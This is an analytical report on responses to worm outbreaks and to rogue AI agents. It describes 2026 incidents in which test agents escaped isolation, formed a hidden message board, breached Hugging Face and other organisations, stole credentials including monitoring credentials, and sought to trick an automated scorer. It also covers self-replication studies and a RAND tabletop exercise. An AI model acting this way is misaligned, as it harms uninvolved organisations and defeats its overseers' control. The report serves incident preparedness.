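The same thing nearly happened with Conficker. In January 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. On 28 January it asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, for help with the fees, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN. Neustar, which ran the registry (the master list) of .biz names, also contacted ICANN because it thought the arrangement was unsustainable. Also on 28 January, the volunteer Shadowserver Foundation set up a mailing list for people working on the worm, nearly all of whom knew one another.

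By coincidence, many of them were due at a conference on domain-name security in Atlanta the following week. On 3 February, ICANN's executives and lawyers met there with the FBI, Microsoft, several researchers and the three companies that managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The registries agreed to block the names themselves, so nobody would have to buy them one at a time. ICANN waived its fees, which no one had asked it to do before. The plan also needed China's cooperation, because the second version of the worm used names ending in .cn. The group was somewhat anxious as it prepared its request, and the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday.

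On 12 February Microsoft announced the coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. By that day the group held every domain name the worm would try over the next ten days.

The author responded four days after the announcement with a version that could receive code without the domain names. A further version, which most of the group called Conficker C, followed at the end of February. From 1 April its copies would draw on 50,000 names a day, 200 times as many as before, spread over more than 100 domain endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had under three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block the names, and some of those registries had barely heard of the worm.

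ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency. Piscitello records that some of its contact details were wrong and others led to people without authority to act. Some registries would not block anything without a court order, even though the blocklist changed daily and a delay of even one day could make it useless. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The Rendon Group attributes this to a misunderstanding and reports that the vast majority of countries eventually cooperated.

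The group also had to avoid breaking legitimate websites, since some of the calculated names already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that the worm would try on 13 March, and millions of infected machines contacting it at once might have overwhelmed the company's site. Southwest redirected the traffic to the group's computers. Registries wrongly shut a few sites and restored them when the owners complained.

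Meanwhile, volunteers with full-time jobs were checking the lists at night. On 10 and 17 March they failed to block a total of two or three domain names, and some infected machines upgraded to version C. The older versions tried every name on the daily list, so one missed name could reach most of the machines running them. Each copy of version C would try only 500 of its 50,000 names, so one missed name would reach about 1% of machines in a day. This is probably one reason members kept treating the older versions as the more important fight, even after public attention had moved to version C.

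The group had blocked every domain name by 1 April, and nothing happened that day. Newspapers and television had warned the public of a catastrophe that the group did not expect on that date. A week later, machines running version C passed a new program directly to one another, without using domain names. The program installed fake antivirus software that pressed users to pay, along with software for sending spam, and it removed itself on 3 May. The worm's author seems to have rented the machines to a criminal gang.

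### What the Working Group achieved and what it called failures

Fourteen of the 15 people interviewed by The Rendon Group thought the effort had succeeded, fully or with qualifications, in preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, and they also reviewed the draft history. No major attack took place, but The Rendon Group acknowledges that the worm's author may have been scared off by the publicity or may never have intended an attack, and that he or she did not seem to try very hard. There is stronger evidence that the effort achieved something narrower, since the author is not known to have sent anything after March 2009 to the millions of machines carrying older versions of the worm.

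The group's work also led ICANN and the registries for general endings such as .com to create a formal emergency procedure that lets a registry facing a security threat ask for release from parts of its contract. Piscitello still thought blocking domains was a poor long-term defence, because the worm's author could lengthen the list with a small change to the code, while the defenders had to recruit another country for each new ending.

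Members judged the clean-up most harshly, with one calling it an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the older versions. Blocking the domain names had cut the machines off from the worm's author but had not removed the worm or closed the flaw it used. The group had no authority over the owners and no money to help them. Some owners ran pirated copies of Windows and avoided updates, and others cleaned a machine only to reinfect it from a USB stick. Hospitals had the same trouble with medical equipment. Internet providers could have warned their customers, but the group contacted them through whoever its members happened to know. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, still directs readers to counts of infected machines, and warns that finding Conficker on a network means that very old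 systems are running there.

Nobody publicly identified the author either. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard layout before running, which led some researchers to suspect a Ukrainian who wanted to avoid breaking local law. There was little other public evidence. Most members thought catching the author was a job for the police, but some were unsure how they could help.

Relations with the US government were poor. Officials joined the mailing lists and took information without giving much back, and one member described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That was a little unfair, since the government funded the institute that produced some of the most useful analysis of the worm. But staff from the government's computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March, about six weeks after the Atlanta meeting. Permanent groups for sharing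 such information are more common now.

By late March the group's main list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into six subgroups. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the split was necessary and largely successful, and some wished it had happened sooner, but the subgroups then shared too little information with each other. When asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. Volunteers burned out, and one task that needed six months never started because everyone assumed the emergency would be over by then. Members suggested paying a few staff to track daily work.

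The interviewer also asked some of them whether they could have handled two worms of this size at once. One thought they would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance". A third believed this had already happened, and that Zeus, a program that steals bank details, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

Defenders could block Conficker's domains in advance because every copy of the worm calculated the same list, which they could work out from its code. An AI agent may well have no such list. If it uses ordinary commercial services to store files or pass messages, responders can't block those services without cutting off everyone else who uses them.

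In another respect, Conficker is the best precedent of the five, because the responders faced an opponent who watched them and adapted. The person or people who wrote it needed days or weeks to produce each new version. An agent might change its approach within the hour, and a coalition that took three weeks to contact the country registries would fall behind. The remaining lessons, which have little to do with domain names, are that responders to an agent would need correct contact details for people with authority, money to continue after the first two weeks, and somebody responsible for cleaning machines whose owners don't know they have a problem.

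### WannaCry, a lucky registration and an untested plan

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017, locking files and demanding payment. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Like Conficker, it used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, in this case two months earlier.

Before locking a machine, each copy of the worm tried to contact one long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned, and stopped only if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed the name and registered it for about ten dollars, hoping to count infected machines. He found out afterwards that he had triggered a kill switch. Nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows for certain why the kill switch was there.

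The registration slowed the outbreak but did not end it. Files that the worm had already locked stayed locked, and unpatched machines remained open to any later version that did not check for the domain. The switch also worked only on machines that could reach the domain, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to ask IT departments not to block it, although they would normally block an address that a worm was trying to contact. A hospital that cut its internet connection in response to the outbreak could have removed the protection from machines that were already infected.

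Timing seems to have mattered a good deal in England. The worm locked devices at 34 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals and other services), and 29 of those trusts were in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England thinks this is because the worm arrived there earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain name.

The National Audit Office counted at least 80 affected trusts out of 236. The worm had locked devices at 34 of them, while the other 46 reported disruption but not infection. Some had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Others had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because they had received no central advice in time. More than half of the affected trusts were therefore disrupted mainly by the response or by problems at another trust. The NHS recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total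 at about 19,500. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

The Department of Health had a plan for a cyber attack, which set out the roles of national and local bodies. It had not tested the plan locally, and the NHS had never rehearsed a national cyber attack. On the day, different trusts reported the problem to NHS England, NHS Digital (which ran the national computer systems) or the local police. Several bodies sent back advice, much of it by email, which many trusts had switched off. As a result, some trusts did not receive a message on 14 May advising them not to pay the ransom. Administrators had cut themselves off in the same way in 1988. No plan covered staff sharing information over WhatsApp on their own phones, but by all accounts it worked well. NHS England's IT team had nobody on call, but people came in anyway.

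The auditors blame the confusion over leadership on the lack of rehearsal. This is plausible, although they had no rehearsed health service to compare it with. An exercise would not have patched any computers. NHS Digital had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed, but it had no power to make them improve. A rehearsal would have been most likely to help the trusts that shut systems down because they had no instructions, since it would probably have shown that nobody knew who should give them.

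The kill switch is a poor guide to stopping an agent that runs its own copy of a model, because responders can't expect the agent to contain one. Where the model stays with a provider, the provider can cut off access, and responders can plan for and test that cut-off in advance. The lesson about the untested plan doesn't depend on the worm's design, and an agent would, if anything, make it more pressing. The NHS needed several hours to work out what was happening and how far it had spread, even though the worm did the same thing on every machine.

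### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

Six and a half weeks later, on 27 June 2017, the NotPetya worm began spreading from Ukraine, where attackers had planted it in an update to a widely used accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and could also reuse passwords it found on infected machines. Fixing that one flaw was therefore not enough to keep a network safe, even before AI agents were a concern. An organisation that had patched nearly every machine after WannaCry could still lose its whole network through one it had missed.

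NotPetya's best-known victim was Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which carried about one in seven of the world's containers. The attack disrupted loading and unloading at 76 of its ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Smith (2017) reported in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* that Maersk was reopening its most important applications on 3 July, less than a week after the attack.

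Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in "a heroic effort over ten days", according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He thought such a job would normally take six months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* instead reports more than 60,000 infected PCs and five weeks to rebuild everything. Neither source is neutral, since Snabe was praising his own employees and Deloitte, which sent over 130 people to help, was advertising its work. The ten days may have covered the systems Maersk needed to trade, and the five weeks the rest.

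Maersk kept most of its business going in the meantime. Snabe said volume fell 20% while the company was working essentially without computers, Supply Chain Dive reports. In its third-quarter results, Maersk put the cost to its profits at $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*.

Maersk was also lucky. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company kept its directory of users and access rights on about 150 servers, which synced with one another so that any of them could replace a lost one. The worm wiped all but one of them at nearly the same time. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline before the attack, and staff carried its data to England to start rebuilding.

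An organisation therefore needs a copy of its most important systems that nothing on the network can reach, and it should know how it would work by hand for a week or two. The same applies to an incident involving an AI agent, but recovery would be harder. NotPetya destroyed data and made no effort to hide, so Maersk could be fairly confident that a reinstalled machine was clean. An agent might have entered weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups could contain its programs too. It might also have passwords that still work on the new machines. Responders would have to find out when it arrived before choosing a backup, and change every password it might have seen before reconnecting anything.

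The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion, a White House figure that Greenberg also reported. Maersk's loss would be about 3% of that. Nobody has published a full count, and many victims had no obligation to disclose their losses.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack. In January 2018, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had attributed the worm to Russian military intelligence. Britain and then the United States did so publicly on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the outbreak. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had also infected Russian computers (Fortune, 2018). US prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in October 2020.

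Even by Deloitte's longer estimate, Maersk finished rebuilding more than six months before the British and American governments named a culprit. Its engineers needed to know how the worm spread, but not who had sent it. Attribution mattered more to insurers and to governments considering sanctions. Zurich, for example, refused a claim of about $100 million from the food company Mondelez, arguing that its policy excluded hostile acts by governments, and the two did not settle until 2022.

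The long wait had as much to do with how governments handle intelligence and diplomacy as with the worm itself, so it would not necessarily be shorter for an AI agent. If the agent's model ran at a provider with good records, the provider might identify the customer's account within hours, but a government would still have to decide whether the customer had ordered the damage and whether to say so publicly. In an exercise that lasts an afternoon, players should probably have to make every important decision before they learn who was responsible.

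## Has anything like this already happened?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other companies' computers without being told to. No model is known to have copied itself to new machines in these incidents, which would be the hardest kind of spread to stop.

The OpenAI case has by far the fullest public record. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for what its staff noticed before that week and how they responded afterwards.

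### Signals before the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well new models could exploit flaws in software. Its test, ExploitGym, consists of hacking problems, some of which may have no solution. The company had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI was the operator, provided the models and ran the test environment, so it controlled more of the incident than most responders will.

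On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. On 26 May, agents used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, says that in late May an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.

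On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Not acting sooner may have looked reasonable at the time, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking. The responders therefore had an innocent explanation that was partly true. An exercise could recreate this by giving players an alert with a correct but incomplete explanation of it.

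The agents used the store so heavily that it went down late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online and told JFrog, which develops the software, about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

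This was decent work by the usual standards of computer security. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though only as a side effect. But the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or see why the messages mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already come across it. They fixed a software flaw, then gave the same kind of agent the same difficult problems. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

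### Two companies investigate the same incident

OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, sending a total of 70,000 messages. Forlini writes that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face gradually.

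OpenAI was running these models, so it could have cut off every agent at once if it had known what they were doing, while Hugging Face could act only on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to separate real warnings from routine noise, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last action to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Without knowing who was behind the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

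During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish incident responders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

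Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and vet such a model before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. This is one company's experience, and it did not name the providers. Organisations may also be able to avoid the problem by arranging access in advance, since OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams wider use of its models. Responders can try their chosen model on an old attack log to see whether it will analyse it.

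Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It still did not know which model the agents used, and suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

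On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity inside the company. By the time responders began stopping the tests that afternoon, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day of comparing their findings, the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

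The timestamps in OpenAI's report, together with noze's date for the agents' last action, allow a rough calculation of the delays.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 54 days |
| Rebuilt store comes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| First code run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Agents' last action in the intrusion, 13 July | 46 hours |
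| First code run on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 5½ hours |

The comparison in this table is a little unfair to OpenAI, which looks much slower than Hugging Face. OpenAI had to distinguish forbidden hacking from the hacking it had requested, while Hugging Face saw an intruder where there should have been none. Both companies had to do much of this work at weekends. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday, and the main attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

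### Stopping the models and telling others

OpenAI widened its shutdown in stages. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked ExploitGym entirely the same day. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models responsible and locked down their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

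Some of this delay was probably a choice, because OpenAI started with the tests and stopped the models only later. Still, OpenAI was late to find the last version, even though it had built all of them. When a player in an exercise says "we would turn the model off", the facilitator should ask how many versions are running and who keeps a list of them.

OpenAI also had to notify other companies. On 28 July it disclosed that, during the incident, the agents had used login details exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of the services directly and had seen no evidence of wider harm to them. The agents had begun using the storage account on 9 July, almost three weeks before this public update.

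OpenAI's explanation of the agents' goal also changed. In July, the company said they were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI explained in August that its own version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to get around, so the effort gained them nothing. A responder who relied on the first explanation would have expected the agents to stop once they had the answers.

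Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain in 2017, called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He had a point, because the July text described the test environment as highly isolated and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity, but did not mention the sighting in May or the decision in June. OpenAI disclosed both in August.

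### OpenAI's new rules for responders

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule about stopping activity after an alert. Automated monitors now check the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

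OpenAI calculates that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company had improved the monitors with hindsight, and detection was only part of the problem. In June, a tool raised an alert and people worked out much of what was happening, but they didn't stop the run.

The rule about pausing seems more important for that reason. The June alert was not false, so under the new rule the team would have had to pause the run two weeks before the breach, if the alert counted as severe enough. OpenAI is still developing the severity levels that would settle this. It also promises to specify which teams must join a response and who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems, notify others or approve a restart. OpenAI has not published the results of any exercise that tested these plans.

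### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Its staff started on 23 July and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They stopped all hacking tests on the first day, and by the second they had found three incidents. The models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while looking for targets that were supposed to be fictional. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests. Because of the misunderstanding, the models had internet access even though they had been told they did not.

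The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the last incident. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a live database.

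In another case, a Claude model published a harmful software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. The library's automatic checks removed the package without anyone at Anthropic, Irregular or the security company knowing there was a decision to make.

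The three models also behaved differently. The oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, another convinced itself that the internet was a simulation, and the newest stopped when it realised it had reached a real company. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Even the newest model had broken in before it stopped, so responders should not count on an agent noticing its mistake in time.

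Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. People could disagree about whether they would count as control incidents under the US agencies' later definition, because the models had been told to break into something and nobody had told them where to stop.

In the first week of August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also breached an unnamed company and altered its internal systems, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular had run this test too, and told reporters that the cause was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed, not an escape or a sophisticated attack. A single supplier's mistake had therefore affected at least two model providers and several companies that had no involvement in either test. A realistic inject based on this incident would have the contractor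 call to say that another customer has found a fault, and the players would have to decide whether to stop their own tests before they have found any damage.

Meta said little about detection or notification. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular notified "the company", which could mean Meta or the victim. Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts.

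There is even less detail about Google's case. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, but does not explain how Google found out or when it told the victims. It also reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but it is hard to dismiss because neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached had noticed anything until someone reviewed the records.

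Not every such event reaches an outsider. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of its tests, which had started nine days earlier on networks built to imitate real ones. The institute had identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

### Can agents spread by themselves?

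Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of its test environment in any of the three incidents. OpenAI's chronology details what the agents took and where they stored it, and has no entry in which a model's weights left the company. This is weaker evidence than an explicit denial, but a list that includes individual messages and accounts would probably have included such an event. Meta and Google have published too little to support a conclusion either way.

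Some descriptions of the incidents could mislead. Hugging Face called the intruder's command system "self-migrating", but this refers to the channel for sending orders, which moved between public services. The model itself did not need to move. The agents were a "swarm" only in the sense that separate runs shared notes and divided up the work.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two open-weight models created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of laboratory trials. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the separate skills a model would need to spread on its own. The best models managed many of these skills but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The institute concluded that models at the time posed no credible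 threat of replicating themselves.

The Fudan result is weak evidence about real outbreaks, because the researchers gave each model access to its own files and a machine that could run them, and nobody was trying to stop it. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to obtain both and keep them. Leading companies guard their models' weights, and a copy of a large model needs expensive hardware, where somebody may notice it running.

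But both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current agents cannot do. The OpenAI incident also weakens part of the sceptical case, because agents found working credentials, used other people's accounts for storage and kept access to outside computers for days. They did not have to obtain a model's weights or find hardware to run them, though, and no public incident has shown an agent doing both without help.

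The agents ran code on 41 of another company's servers without copying themselves. An organisation with time for only one exercise should probably use a case like this one, in which the model stays with its provider, separate agents share what they find, and a company other than the one running them notices first.

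## What have exercises about runaway AI agents found?

Few published exercises have examined how people would respond to an AI agent that nobody controls. Two did so in the spring of 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, ran one four times and published a detailed after-action report. The other was a single conference session with a short public summary. Most other AI exercises have concerned criminals or governments that use AI, or attackers who break into an AI system.

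### RAND's exercise and its players

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the runs. Infinite Potential is also the name of RAND's platform for exercises about crises that advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), might cause. AGI is hypothetical, and one common definition is an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

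The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents one department but does not have to imitate its head. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then assess what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president.

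A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them. It has two turns, and players usually get worse news in the second. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the agents spread in the second turn whatever the players decided in the first. RAND sometimes calls these sessions games, but their fixed script makes them closer to tabletop exercises than to wargames.

Fifty people took part in the four runs.

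| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

The table lists only 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually report how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials and the analysts saw things differently. A finding from all four runs is more useful than one from two, because it must have come up among the officials as well.

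The officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from agencies that an AI crisis might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by earlier invitees or its own experts. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it probably favours those who already take AI risks seriously.

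### What the players learned, and when

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government does not know who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president. Options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

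The second turn takes place a week later. The briefing confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. The players decide what to do next, and the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions.

RAND set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. The real incidents of summer 2026 were much milder, since those agents took data and credentials but did not seize factories. The exercise's second turn would probably meet the Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control, but none of the real incidents did.

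A week is a fairly optimistic time for identifying the culprit. OpenAI took about nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, even though it had their records. RAND's players were told who was responsible in a briefing, so in the second turn they did not have to weigh conflicting technical evidence or decide whether to believe a company that denied owning the agents.

The published scenario also does not specify whether the agents ran copies of a model on the machines they took over. Some players wanted to capture and study versions of the model, which suggests that they pictured copies. If the model had run only on a provider's servers, the obvious first step would have been to ask the provider to cut off the agents' access, but Smith and colleagues do not report this option.

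### The suspected culprit decided the response

In every run, the players debated who was behind the first attack and whether China was involved. If China had launched it, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition and would want China in it. If a rogue agent was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

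The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against an agent. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in faster attribution of attacks involving AI.

This is probably the exercise's most useful finding, because it depends little on how likely the scenario is. Rubel thought games could reveal hidden relationships of this kind. The finding also suggests that a wrong guess in the first few days could be worse than no guess, since a government that has just threatened China may struggle to get its help a week later.

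The people repairing the networks have less need to know who was responsible, as Maersk's recovery from NotPetya showed. RAND's players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label is a little generous, because isolating a data centre might seriously disrupt its customers.

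Players in all the runs also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards disruptive preventive measures and more aggressive responses. This is somewhat worrying, because they did not yet know whom they would be acting against.

In all four runs, the players thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue agent, and they suggested setting up a back channel, an informal line of communication, before any crisis. But every role was American, so the exercise can't show whether China would have cooperated. China might have suspected that the agents were an American weapon. The players also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a Chinese official might have struggled to tell such deterrence from preparation for an attack.

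### Which machines to switch off, and how to fight back

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to disconnect important infrastructure from attack, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They were unsure which systems were most vulnerable, so they asked for a list of what to unplug first. Without one, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers whole parts of the economy, such as energy and health care, so it would be little help in deciding which individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect.

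The companies that build and run the machines would have to help, including foreign ones, because the United States may have imported many of the robots. Some players thought that off switches should be physical parts of the machines, since an agent that had compromised a machine might also disable a software switch. In two runs, the players worked backwards from the crisis to consider what could have prevented it or softened its effects, and they discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. Players knew that emergency measures would seriously affect the economy and daily life, but they had no estimates of those effects.

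In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment with a burst of energy. The more drastic options would presumably have destroyed some equipment the players were trying to save. All the groups wanted backup systems that could take over essential services such as finance, food and health care.

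In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government would have no trustworthy way to coordinate its response. Surprisingly, Smith and colleagues record this concern from only one group, even though responders to both the Morris worm and WannaCry sent advice that people could not receive.

At least some players in every run thought the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks that use AI, and they wanted a plan for keeping AI research and development going during the crisis. Isolating suspect data centres would make that difficult, because the research depends on them.

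Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Both agreed that the government would need effective messages, but neither settled what those messages should ask civilians to do. Some players favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse by wrecking systems needed to end the crisis.

The players also wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology so that they could communicate with them. Understanding them may be difficult even with access to the agents' messages, which RAND's players did not have. OpenAI had its own agents' messages to study, yet it changed its explanation of their goals between July and August 2026. The players suggested that the government should at least write rules of engagement for such opponents in advance, to guide decisions about when and how to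 act against them.

### "Nearly impossible" to counter

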